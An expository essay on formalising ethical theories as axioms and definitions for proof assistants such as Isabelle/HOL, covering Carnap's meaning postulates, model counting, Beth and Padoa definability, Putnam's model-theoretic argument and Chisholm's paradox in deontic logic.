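# Encoding an ethical theory as axioms and definitions that a machine can check

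## Axioms, interpretations and meaning postulates: the background

Philosophers and computer scientists sometimes encode an ethical theory, writing it as axioms and definitions in a formal language so that software can check what follows from it. Examples include encodings of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative and of Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. Checking the logic is easier than making a symbol such as "free", "right" or "ought" stand for what the theory means by it. The software uses only the form of the formulas, so it would accept the same proof if every "right" in it were replaced with an unrelated word.

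One reason to encode an ethical theory is that ethical arguments are long and their prose can hide missing premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and fixed some minor faults in Gewirth's argument when they encoded it in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). The method is also used outside ethics. In *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), two separate programs check the theorems about Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

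The other reason is to give machines explicit principles. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe a system in which an AI planner proposes an action and a separate reasoner checks it against written norms before it is carried out. This check works however the planner reached its proposal, but only if the norms have the right consequences, and simple norms often don't. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that a bare rule against causing harm forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient, which presumably nobody who wrote the rule would have intended.

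### Formal theories and their models

A formal language has some symbols with a fixed logical meaning ("not", "and", "if … then", "every", "some") and others for the subject matter, such as $I$ for "interferes with" and $F$ for "is free". An axiom is a formula that the author assumes without proof. A definition introduces a new symbol as shorthand for something the language could already express. A symbol with no definition is a primitive term, and only the axioms constrain what it can mean. A theorem is a formula that follows from the axioms and definitions.

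Logicians use interpretations to make "follows" precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces the idea with the sentence "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until somebody explains what "he" and "them" refer to. If "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft, the sentence is true or false, and this added information is an interpretation of it. An interpretation of a formal language has a domain, the collection of things that "every" and "some" range over. It also assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each property symbol, and a set of ordered pairs to each symbol for a relation between two things.

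An interpretation in which all the axioms are true is a model of those axioms. This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI language models. A statement follows from the axioms if it is true in every one of their models. A single model in which the statement is false, called a countermodel, therefore shows that it does not follow.

Axioms are consistent if they have at least one model. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of $\{p, q\}$, which is consistent, and $\{p, \neg p\}$, which is not. An inconsistent encoding is useless, because if the axioms have no models, then no statement has a countermodel and every statement follows, including both "everyone ought to lie" and "nobody ought to lie".

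The intended interpretations are those in which the symbols have the meanings they have in the ethical theory. There are usually many, since a theory of freedom, for example, should apply to any group of people, whatever they are doing to each other. The axioms should be true in all of these interpretations and, as far as possible, in no others.

### Carnap's meaning postulates

Logic by itself doesn't supply the connections between the meanings of words. A thirteenth-century textbook by Peter of Spain gives the argument "There is a father. Therefore there is a child." The argument is convincing, but if "father" and "child" become two unrelated symbols, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a domain with one father and no children is a countermodel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an argument may be good even if its formalisation is invalid, because whoever formalised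 it may not have analysed its concepts deeply enough first. Ethical arguments contain many steps that rely on connections like these, for example from "she needs it" to "she has a right to it".

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard remedy its name. Carnap (1952), in *Meaning Postulates*, starts from two sentences:

- "Fido is black or Fido is not black."
- "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married."

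Nobody needs to investigate Fido or Jack to see that both are true. For the sentence about Fido, it's enough to understand "or" and "not". The sentence about Jack also depends on what "bachelor" and "married" mean, and in a formal language where $B$ and $M$ are primitive terms, nothing yet makes it come out true. Carnap therefore adds a postulate:

$$\forall x\,(Bx \rightarrow \neg Mx)$$

For any one person there are four combinations of $B$ and $M$, and the postulate rules out the one in which both hold. It does not imply that whatever is not $M$ is $B$, so it leaves open whether an unmarried woman, or a teapot, falls under $B$. Carnap also gives no rule for what $B$ and $M$ refer to, since the example required only that the two properties be incompatible.

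Relations work the same way. "Warmer than" is transitive (if $a$ is warmer than $b$ and $b$ is warmer than $c$, then $a$ is warmer than $c$), and nothing is warmer than itself. If an author postulates these two facts, it follows that two things are never each warmer than the other. If $a$ were warmer than $b$ and $b$ warmer than $a$, then by transitivity $a$ would be warmer than itself, which contradicts the second postulate. An author can leave this third fact out of the postulates and use it as a test, since a decent encoding of "warmer" should imply it.

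According to Carnap, an author's choice of postulates is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision". For example, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a white bird could be a raven. The author can give "raven" a strong meaning that makes a non-black raven impossible, or a weaker one that makes it possible but very surprising.

These decisions matter more in ethics. "If anyone interferes with a person, that person is not free" looks like the sentence about bachelors. But someone who thinks that a just law interferes with people and still leaves them free will reject it, and that disagreement is about morality or politics, not just about a word. Carnap distinguished meaning postulates from axioms in the usual sense, while W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. An encoding can leave that question open, because a postulate is written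 as an axiom and excludes the same models whatever its status. But readers need to know which axioms they could reasonably reject, and the software doesn't identify them.

Choosing postulates is part of what Carnap called explication, which means replacing an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness and simplicity as the qualities he wanted in an explicatum. Some similarity can be sacrificed for fruitfulness. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but a concept that excluded them was more fruitful for biologists. On this view, no explicatum is the correct one, and people can only ask which serves a given purpose better.

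Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arose only because ordinary language is vague, so nothing is lost when they disappear. Except in easy cases, that reply seems to me less useful to somebody who wants to check another person's argument.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That reply is less useful to somebody who wants to check another person's argument."]

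If the formal operator for "right" behaves differently from a right in Gewirth's sense, a proof about the operator establishes nothing about Gewirth's argument, however fruitful the operator is. A formalization meant to check a theorist's argument therefore has to put similarity to the theorist's own concept first.

### Counting interpretations in a small example

Postulates should exclude unintended models. To check whether they do, the author tests candidate theorems, some of which should follow if the encoding is right and some of which should not. In a small enough case, the author can count the models by hand.

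Suppose a domain has two people, Ann and Ben, with the relation "x interferes with y" and the property "y is free". There are four ordered pairs of people, since each person can interfere with Ann or with Ben. Each pair either belongs to the relation or doesn't, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possibilities. Each person is either free or not, which gives $2^2 = 4$ possibilities, so there are $16 \times 4 = 64$ interpretations. Each row of the table adds one postulate and keeps the earlier ones.

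| Postulate added | Interpretations left | Countermodels to "If Ann interferes with Ben, Ben is not free" | Countermodels to "If nobody interferes with anybody, everybody is free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 | 3 |
| Nobody interferes with himself or herself | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| If anyone interferes with a person, that person is not free | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| If a person is not free, someone interferes with that person | 4 | 0 | 0 |

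The ban on self-interference, $\forall x\,\neg I(x,x)$, settles two of the four pairs and leaves $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ interpretations. Adopting the ban is a decision in Carnap's sense, and someone who thinks that addicts interfere with their own freedom would leave it out. These postulates are still too weak, because in four of the 16 interpretations Ann interferes with Ben but Ben is free.

The next postulate, $\forall x \forall y\,(I(x,y) \rightarrow \neg F(y))$, removes those four and three more. Each person is then in one of three conditions: free with nobody interfering, unfree with nobody interfering, or unfree with somebody interfering. Each person can be interfered with only by the other, so any condition of Ann's can occur with any condition of Ben's, which leaves $3 \times 3 = 9$ interpretations.

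Adding the converse, $\forall y\,(\neg F(y) \rightarrow \exists x\, I(x,y))$, makes "free" equivalent to "nobody interferes". This leaves two possible conditions per person and four of the nine interpretations. It rules out, for example, the case where a landslide traps Ben while Ann is miles away, so that he can't go anywhere although nobody is interfering with him. As the last column of the table shows, "If nobody interferes with anybody, everybody is free" then has no countermodels and becomes a theorem. A theorist who counts only obstruction by other people as a loss of freedom would accept this theorem, but it is unwanted if natural obstacles count too, so whether a postulate is too strong depends on the theory.

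A definition excludes nothing that the old vocabulary allowed, so it can't repair weak postulates. If we define "stranded" as "not free, although nobody interferes", there are still nine interpretations, because each of them already determines who is stranded. If "stranded" were instead a new primitive term with no postulates, each interpretation would split into four, making 36. Adding the definition would reduce them to nine again, which fits Carnap's remark that explicit definitions are a special kind of meaning postulate. A definition can still mislead through the name it introduces, since an author who called the same property "oppressed" would get the same theorems under a very different name.

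Nine interpretations also don't define the concept of freedom, because postulates narrow the range of readings without reducing it to one. Both postulates are still true if "interferes with" means "is taller than" and "free" means "is at least as tall as everyone else".

### What the software does

With three people there are 4,096 interpretations, and with ten there are $2^{110}$, more than $10^{33}$. A model finder is software that searches such a space without listing every interpretation. Nitpick, the model finder that comes with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, looks for an interpretation that makes the axioms and definitions true and the conjecture false (*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, 2019). It turns this search into a very large problem of assigning "true" and "false" to variables, then passes it to a program that specialises in such problems.

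Blanchette (2025) gives a good small example in *Picking Nits*, the Nitpick manual. The conjecture is that if anything belongs to a set $A$, then "the member of $A$" belongs to $A$. Nitpick finds no countermodel with one or two individuals but finds one with three. Two of them are in $A$, so "the member of $A$" has no unique referent, and the logic allows it to denote the third individual, which is outside $A$. When Blanchette adds the condition that $A$ has exactly one member, Nitpick finds no countermodel with up to 50 individuals, and an automatic prover finds a proof.

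The proof is still necessary, because Nitpick by default tries domains of only up to ten individuals and has trouble with infinite ones. For example, the manual gives the conjecture that an arbitrary property holds of the function that adds one to a number. This is not a theorem, but Nitpick finds no counterexample. Nitpick is also useful for checking whether the axioms are consistent. The user asks it to refute the statement "False", and since "False" is false in every model, any countermodel it finds is a model of the axioms.

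A proof assistant does the complementary job of checking each step of a proof down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Isabelle, Lean and Rocq among the many that exist. The "HOL" in Isabelle/HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which "every" can range over properties as well as individuals. Isabelle/HOL can search for a proof, a model and a countermodel of a candidate theorem in parallel, which *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) credits for fast responses. No procedure settles every question in higher-order logic, so sometimes all three searches find nothing.

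Neither kind of tool checks that a statement means what its name suggests. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard defines "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \geq 3$. Lean accepts the definition. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and is not Fermat's theorem.

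Mistakes of this kind matter more now that AI can produce formal proofs quickly. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. People still have to read the definitions. Another AI-generated proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, has around 5,600 lines of essential definitions by Buzzard's count. He had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

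Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that it was proved. That makes sense in mathematics, where a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable. An encoding of an ethical theory doesn't have this protection, because its postulates are the author's own assumptions. A mistaken postulate usually makes more things provable, as the converse did for Ann and Ben.

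## Deciding what to define and what to postulate

Encoding an ethical theory requires choosing, for each important word, whether to define it or leave it as a primitive term with postulates. "Permitted" is easy to define if the encoding already has a symbol for obligation, because in most theories an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. "Obligatory" is harder to define. A simple utilitarian might define the obligatory act as the one that produces the most welfare, but many theories only relate obligation to other things, such as promises and abilities, without defining it.

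No author can define every term. *Definition II* (1991) sets out the standard account, in which the first definition uses only primitive terms and each later one may also use terms already defined. Every chain of definitions therefore ends in primitives, and the author has to decide where. For example, the encoding of Gewirth's argument defines a right through other people's duties not to interfere, so duty and interference must still be either defined or taken as primitive.

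### Two conditions on a definition

A definition adds a new term to an old vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two traditional conditions on it:

- Eliminability: every formula that contains the new term is equivalent to some formula in the old vocabulary.
- Conservativeness: every formula in the old vocabulary that follows with the help of the definition also follows without it.

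A stricter version of conservativeness requires every interpretation of the old vocabulary to extend to one in which the definition holds, so that the definition excludes none of them. The condition is meant to stop people from establishing facts by deciding how to use a word. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation.

It's easy to break this condition by accident. Suppose an author wants "$x$ is wronged" to mean that somebody interferes with $x$, but forgets the "somebody" and writes

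$$W(x) := I(y,x).$$

Since no quantifier binds $y$, the equivalence has to hold for every $y$. Ben is then wronged if and only if Ann interferes with him, and also if and only if he interferes with himself. If the encoding also postulates that nobody interferes with themselves, it follows that Ann doesn't interfere with Ben, and more generally that nobody interferes with anybody. What looked like an abbreviation has let the author prove a claim about how people behave. Writing $\exists y\, I(y,x)$ on the right-hand side fixes this.

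Circular definitions can also leave cases undecided or, worse, produce contradictions. An author might define a right act as one that a virtuous person would do, and a virtuous person as one who does right acts. Each half is plausible, but together they don't settle whether any particular act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition of a predicate $G$ that has both faults. Under this definition, Plato is $G$ if and only if Plato is $G$, which leaves his case open, and Aristotle is $G$ if and only if Aristotle is not $G$, which is a contradiction. Some definitions that look circular are harmless. For example, $m^0 = 1$ and $m^{n+1} = m^n \cdot m$ define powers in terms of smaller powers, and a theorem of arithmetic turns the two equations into an ordinary definition.

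A definition can satisfy both conditions and still make odd statements provable. In Isabelle/HOL every function needs a value for every argument, so the library sets $x/0$ to 0. This makes $5/0 = 3/0$ a theorem, though it has no mathematical interest. Similarly, an ethical encoding with a function for "the person to whom Ann promised this act" has to assign a person even to acts that Ann never promised. Readers shouldn't treat theorems that depend on those assignments as part of the ethics.

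### How Isabelle separates definitions from assumptions

Isabelle has different commands for definitions and postulates. Here is part of the example about Ann and Ben:

```
typedecl person

consts
  I :: "person ⇒ person ⇒ bool"
  F :: "person ⇒ bool"

axiomatization where
  no_self: "∀x. ¬ I x x" and
  unfree:  "∀x y. I x y ⟶ ¬ F y"

definition stranded :: "person ⇒ bool" where
  "stranded y ≡ ¬ F y ∧ (∀x. ¬ I x y)"
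```

The command `consts` introduces primitive terms and gives them a type but no meaning. `I` takes two people and returns true or false, and so far it could be any such relation. `axiomatization` adds postulates, which Isabelle accepts without checking that they are consistent. *The Isabelle/Isar Reference Manual* (Wenzel 2011) marks this command with the warning "(axiomatic!)". `definition` does check its input and rejects a definition whose right-hand side contains the new term or a stray variable, so it would have caught the mistake about "wronged".

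Isabelle's `specification` command, which Rob Arthan and others discuss on the Isabelle mailing list, is a middle way between defining a term and postulating it. The user states a property and proves that something has it. Isabelle then defines the new term using an operator that picks an arbitrary thing with that property. Unlike `axiomatization`, `specification` can't make a consistent encoding inconsistent, because it requires this proof.

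This makes it easy to find an encoding's assumptions. A reader can search the file for `axiomatization` and then look at any further assumptions in the statements of the theorems. It's harder to tell which of these assumptions merely explain a word. Suppose the old vocabulary contains "she needs food" and "others ought to feed her", and the author adds a primitive term for "she has a right to food" with two postulates:

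- If she needs food, she has a right to it.
- If she has a right to food, others ought to feed her.

Suppose we postulate that anyone who needs food has a right to it, and that others ought to provide whatever a person has a right to. Both postulates could pass for explanations of "right", but together they imply that others ought to feed anyone who needs food, which is a moral claim that doesn't contain the word "right". A rough test is therefore whether the postulates are conservative, meaning that they prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. Postulates that fail this test do more than explain a word, and a reader who knows what the word means could still reject them. An ethical theory is supposed to have moral consequences, so it can include such postulates, but the author should present them as premises.

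### Implicit definition and Beth's theorem

Postulates can determine a term completely even if none of them has the form of a definition. They implicitly define a term if, whenever two of their models have the same domain and interpret all the other terms the same way, they also interpret that term the same way. In the example of Ann and Ben, the postulates implicitly define "free" only after the author adds the last one, which leaves one model for each pattern of interference.

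In 1953, the logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, where "every" ranges only over individuals, any term with an implicit definition also has an explicit one. That is, if the axioms fix the term in every model, a single formula in the rest of the vocabulary is equivalent to it in all of them. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, points out that the converse is obvious, since a term with an explicit definition can't vary while everything else stays fixed.

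The lecture slides *Three classical theorems* give an example from arithmetic. Start with the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication but no symbol for "less than". Add the symbol $<$ with the usual axioms: it is a strict linear order, adding the same number to both sides preserves it, and so does multiplying both sides by a positive number. These axioms don't mention squares, but they imply

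$$a < b \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists z\,(z \neq 0 \wedge a + z^2 = b).$$

This works because the square of any number except 0 is positive and every positive real number has a square root.

According to *Beth definability*, the theorem fails if only finite models count, so an author who has compared many small models and found no disagreement can't conclude that a first-order definition exists. Van Benthem notes that the theorem becomes trivial in second-order logic, where "every" and "some" can also range over properties. Suppose a finite list of axioms $A(O)$ implicitly defines "obligatory". Then an act is obligatory if and only if it has some property $X$ for which $A(X)$ is true. This explicit definition is correct because $O$ is the only property that satisfies the axioms, but it adds no information to them.

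### Padoa's method and obligation

In 1900, Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a term can't be defined from a theory's other terms: find two models of the axioms that differ only in how they interpret that term. For example, suppose Ann has promised to return Ben's book but hasn't promised to help a stranger carry a pram upstairs, and she is able to do both. The only postulate is that Ann is able to do any act that is obligatory. All of this holds in each of the three models in the table.

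| Act | Promised | Ann is able to do it | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the book | yes | yes | obligatory | not obligatory | obligatory |
| Helping the stranger | no | yes | not obligatory | not obligatory | obligatory |

Models 1 and 2 differ on the obligation concerning the book, but any formula about promises and abilities has the same truth value in both. So no such formula can define obligation given this postulate.

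Adding a postulate that whatever Ann has promised is obligatory would be a mistake. Combined with the postulate about ability, it implies that Ann never promises anything she can't do, which is a claim about Ann's habits and probably false. A better postulate is that an act is obligatory if Ann has promised it and is able to do it. This excludes Model 2, but Models 1 and 3 still differ about the stranger. Adding the converse would define obligation, so that an act is obligatory if and only if Ann has promised it and is able to do it. But this definition implies that only promises create obligations, which few people believe.

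So Padoa's method proves only that these facts and these postulates don't determine what people ought to do, not that facts never could. A utilitarian can make obligation definable by postulating that the obligatory acts are exactly the ones that produce the most welfare, but anyone who rejects utilitarianism will reject that postulate.

Many philosophers think that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Models 1 and 2 are compatible with supervenience because they are two interpretations of "obligatory" for the same situation. They correspond to rival moral views, and supporters of both views can believe in supervenience. In an example adapted from van Benthem, the only axiom is that either exactly the promised acts are obligatory or exactly the unpromised ones are. Within any one model, acts that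 are alike in whether Ann has promised them are also alike in whether they are obligatory. But two models with the same promises can differ on whether an act is obligatory for every act, so the axiom doesn't define obligation.

If the facts fix the obligations across all models of a first-order theory, then Beth's theorem provides an explicit definition of obligation in terms of the facts. This is awkward for philosophers who like supervenience because supervenience seems to connect morality with facts without reducing one to the other. Van Benthem suggests that even an explicit definition needn't be a burdensome reduction if it is too unwieldy for people to use.

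An author can apply Padoa's method to a term such as obligation (`O`) in Isabelle by declaring a second symbol `O'`, repeating every postulate about `O` with `O'` in its place, and asking Nitpick for a countermodel to the statement that `O` and `O'` are the same. Any countermodel is a case in which the postulates do not determine what is obligatory.

### How far axioms can fix an interpretation

Even if the postulates fix the meaning of "obligatory" given the meanings of the other terms, axioms alone can't fix what all the terms refer to. If we replace each object in a model with a different one and adjust the properties and relations to match, we get an isomorphic copy in which exactly the same sentences are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, David Hilbert reputedly said that geometry could be about tables, chairs and beer mugs instead of points,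 lines and planes, as long as they stood in the right relations.

Mathematicians can usually ignore the difference between isomorphic models. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, treats such models as the same interpretation and calls the search for what mathematical objects really are "a wild goose chase". The difference matters in ethics because somebody may act on the conclusions. Suppose Ann is interfering with Ben. Swapping the two people throughout gives an isomorphic model in which Ben is interfering with Ann, and a robot that used this model would stop the wrong person.

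It would still be useful if axioms could fix everything except the identity of the objects, so that all their models were isomorphic. Logicians call such axioms categorical. First-order axioms can be categorical if they limit the domain to a fixed finite number of things. But by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a countable set of first-order axioms with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. Models of different sizes can't be isomorphic, so such a set is never categorical.

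If an encoding measures welfare in real numbers and describes those numbers with first-order axioms, some models of the axioms will contain a gain in welfare that is greater than zero but so small that no finite number of such gains adds up to one unit. These are called non-standard models, an idea the logician Thoralf Skolem introduced for arithmetic and set theory in papers from 1922 to 1934. A utilitarian who believes that enough small gains always outweigh one large loss would want to exclude these models, but no list of first-order axioms can exclude them.

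Second-order axioms can exclude infinitesimal gains. The usual second-order axioms for the real numbers include the statement that every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. If $e$ is an infinitesimal gain, then 1 is an upper bound of the set $\{e, 2e, 3e, \ldots\}$. But if $s$ is any upper bound, then so is $s - e$, because $(n+1)e \leq s$ implies $ne \leq s - e$. The set therefore has no least upper bound, which contradicts the axiom. The usual second-order axioms have only one model up to isomorphism.

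The proof works only if "every set" covers all sets. Leon Henkin gave second-order and higher-order logic a weaker semantics, in which "every set" may range over only some of the sets, as long as these include all those the language can define. If a Henkin model leaves out $\{e, 2e, 3e, \ldots\}$, the axiom can be true even though the tiny gain exists. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) uses this to argue that switching to second-order logic doesn't solve the problem, since nothing in the formalism excludes the Henkin models.

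This applies to Isabelle/HOL as well, because its theorems are true in all Henkin models, not just the intended ones. Isabelle proves that enough small gains always add up to one unit, but in a non-standard model, "enough" may be a non-standard number that nobody could reach by counting. The difference between Henkin models and intended models disappears for finite domains, where a formula can define any set by listing its members. Henkin models therefore don't affect an encoding about a few people and a few acts, but they might affect one about all future generations or exact amounts of welfare.

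### Putnam's argument and the replies to it

Putnam thought that the problem extended to all language. He imagined an ideal scientific theory that was consistent and agreed with every observation, and argued that it could not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the steps, assuming that the world is infinite and that this is part of the theory:

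1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a consistent first-order theory has a model.
2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it also has a model of the same size as the world.
3. If we replace each object in that model with an object in the world and adjust the predicates to match, we get an interpretation about real things in which the theory is true.

Anyone who thinks the theory might still be false has to explain why this isn't the intended interpretation. One natural answer is that words are causally connected to what they refer to. For example, people say "cat" because of cats. Putnam replied that this is "just adding more theory", since "causes" is another word we could reinterpret.

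Any consistent encoding has a model, whether its author believes in rights or denies that there are any. So an encoder shouldn't treat a model found by Nitpick as evidence that the axioms are morally right.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gave the best-known reply. He agreed that a theory can't give all of its own words their meanings at once, but he thought Putnam had confused a constraint with a theory about the constraint. If reference depends on causal connections, an interpretation has to respect the actual connections, not just make the sentence "reference depends on causal connections" true. Lewis himself preferred a different constraint, based on how natural a class of things is. Some classes correspond to real similarities in nature, while most are arbitrary, and the less arbitrary a class is, the more eligible it is to be the meaning of a word. His example of a poor candidate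 was the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

This reply has drawbacks. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) observes that it requires classes to be real and to divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Williams (2007) describes conditions under which eligibility would select the wrong interpretation. The reply also may not help much with moral words. A moral realist may think that obligatory acts have something objectively in common, but someone who thinks that people invented morality has no reason to believe that "obligatory" picks out a natural class.

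An encoder faces only the ordinary problem of adding new words to a language that already has meanings, which Lewis distinguishes from the general problem. A detective who describes what Jack the Ripper did is using old words to explain a new name. If the detective suspects a couple, the same theory can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together. Postulates for "right", "duty" and "interference" can introduce these terms in the same way, provided that readers already understand "person", "act" and "promise". The new terms may still have more than one possible interpretation, but Lewis regards this moderate indeterminacy as normal.

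Other philosophers hold an inferential-role account, on which the meaning of a word lies in the inferences people make with it rather than primarily in what it refers to. To understand "and", for example, is to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". This suits encoders, since postulates are a way of writing down inferences. But not every set of rules gives a word a sensible meaning. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets people infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so anything follows from anything. A common response is to require the rules for a new word to be conservative, meaning that they don't let people prove anything new that doesn't contain the word. The rules for "tonk" fail this test, but so do the two postulates about the right to food, so by this standard they do more than give the meaning of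 "right".

The other problem is that people use words for more than inferring one sentence from another. They apply "in pain" to what they see, and they act on "ought". An encoding leaves out these uses, so it captures at most part of a moral word's role. Putnam's own solution was that either the use of a language already fixes its interpretation or nothing can: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." So the people who write and apply an encoding have to supply its interpretation.

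### Quine on truth by meaning alone

Carnap's distinction between meaning postulates and other axioms assumes that some sentences are true just because of what their words mean. Quine attacked this assumption in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). "No unmarried man is married" is true by logic alone. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so Quine asked what makes two expressions synonyms. A dictionary can't make them synonyms, because lexicographers report synonymy that they believe already exists. Applying to the same things isn't enough either, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to the same creatures but differ in meaning. We could require that the expressions *necessarily* apply to the same things, but Quine thought this kind of necessity made sense only if we already understood truth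 by meaning, so the explanation would be circular.

Quine concluded that we test our beliefs together and could revise any of them, even the laws of logic, if we changed enough of the others. Carnap replied that it is hard to tell which sentences are true by meaning because ordinary words are vague. For example, it is unclear whether "everything green is extended" is true by meaning, because nobody has decided whether a single point can be green. The designer of an artificial language can decide and record the decision in the postulates. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson also objected to Quine, arguing that if there were no such thing as two sentences having the same meaning, it would be hard to see how sentences could have meanings at all.

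An encoding is an artificial language of the kind Carnap had in mind. Even Quine allowed that a definition can create a synonym if it introduces new notation purely as an abbreviation, so his criticism doesn't apply to the definition of "stranded" in the Isabelle example. He would still object to the claim that this symbol means what an English speaker means by "stranded", and an encoder needs claims of that sort to check somebody else's argument. Quine also seems right that when an encoding implies something absurd, the author can give up any of the postulates that led to it, including one labelled a meaning postulate.

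### What an encoder can reasonably seek

An ethical theory has to apply to many situations, so an encoder should aim for a class of acceptable models, not a single one. The class should include a model of every situation the theory allows. If the theory settles a question about a situation, its answer should hold in every model of that situation. If the theory leaves the question open, the answer should be yes in some of those models and no in others.

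Padoa's method is useful here because it shows which questions the postulates leave open. Ann has to help the stranger in Model 3 but not in Model 1. If the theorist takes no position on helping strangers, both models are acceptable and the postulates need no repair. If the theorist thinks that Ann must help, the encoding needs another postulate to exclude Model 1.

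## Choosing a logic of obligation

In the examples about Ann's promises, "obligatory" was a property of acts. Ethical theories also contain sentences such as "if you do not keep a promise, you ought to apologise", in which "ought" combines with "if" and "not". A logic of obligation, or deontic logic, is a set of postulates about these combinations. Authors usually borrow one instead of writing their own, and everything it implies then becomes part of their encoding.

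### Standard deontic logic

Most deontic logics attach "ought" to whole sentences, so $O\,p$ means "it ought to be the case that $p$". Standard deontic logic explains this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, a world in which everything is as it ought to be. $O\,p$ is true at a world if $p$ is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and $p$ is permitted if it is true in at least one of them. Two principles follow:

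- **K:** $O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (O\,p \rightarrow O\,q)$. If all the ideal alternatives make both $p \rightarrow q$ and $p$ true, they all make $q$ true.
- **D:** $\neg(O\,p \wedge O\,\neg p)$. There is at least one ideal alternative, and $p$ can't be both true and false in it.

Benzmüller and colleagues call the logic "unusually simple and elegant", and it is easy to extend with operators for time or knowledge. But D rules out moral dilemmas, which some theories accept. Also, "$p$ or $q$" is true wherever $p$ is, so a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, one of more than a dozen puzzles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. It is perhaps acceptable, since somebody who burns the letter still violates the duty to post it, but contrary-to-duty obligations cause worse problems.

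### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need his help. The table gives his four sentences, their usual translation, and a case with the same structure that Benzmüller and colleagues found in European data protection law. In the translation, $g$ means that the man goes to help and $t$ means that he tells his neighbours he is coming.

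| Chisholm's sentence | Translation | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| The man ought to go and help his neighbours. | $O\,g$ | A company ought to process personal data lawfully. |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | $O(g \rightarrow t)$ | It ought to be that if the company processes data lawfully, it keeps them. |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | $\neg g \rightarrow O\,\neg t$ | If the company processes data unlawfully, it ought to erase them. |
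| He does not go. | $\neg g$ | The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. |

As Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, points out, the four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, however, the translations contradict each other:

1. $O\,g$ and $O(g \rightarrow t)$ imply $O\,t$, by K.
2. $\neg g$ and $\neg g \rightarrow O\,\neg t$ imply $O\,\neg t$.
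3. D rules out having both.

Translating either conditional differently removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the second sentence becomes $g \rightarrow O\,t$, it follows from the fourth, because any conditional with a false first part is true in this logic. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from the first, because the man goes in every ideal alternative.

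The data protection case shows how this affects an automated reasoner. The duties to process data lawfully and to erase unlawfully processed data come from the General Data Protection Regulation, while the duty to keep the data might come from a contract with the customer. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded these duties in Isabelle/HOL with standard deontic logic, and added a person called Mary, unconnected to the data. Nitpick found no model of the axioms, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers then derived that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to erase them, and that somebody ought to kill Mary. None of the norms concerns killing, and the last result follows only because contradictory axioms imply everything.

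### Ranking worlds: system E

Conditional obligation, $O(B|A)$, avoids the contradiction. Lennart Åqvist's system E compares worlds using a betterness relation, and $O(B|A)$ is true if $B$ is true in all the best of the worlds where $A$ is true. An unconditional obligation $O\,B$ has a condition that is always true, so it requires $B$ to be true in the best of all worlds.

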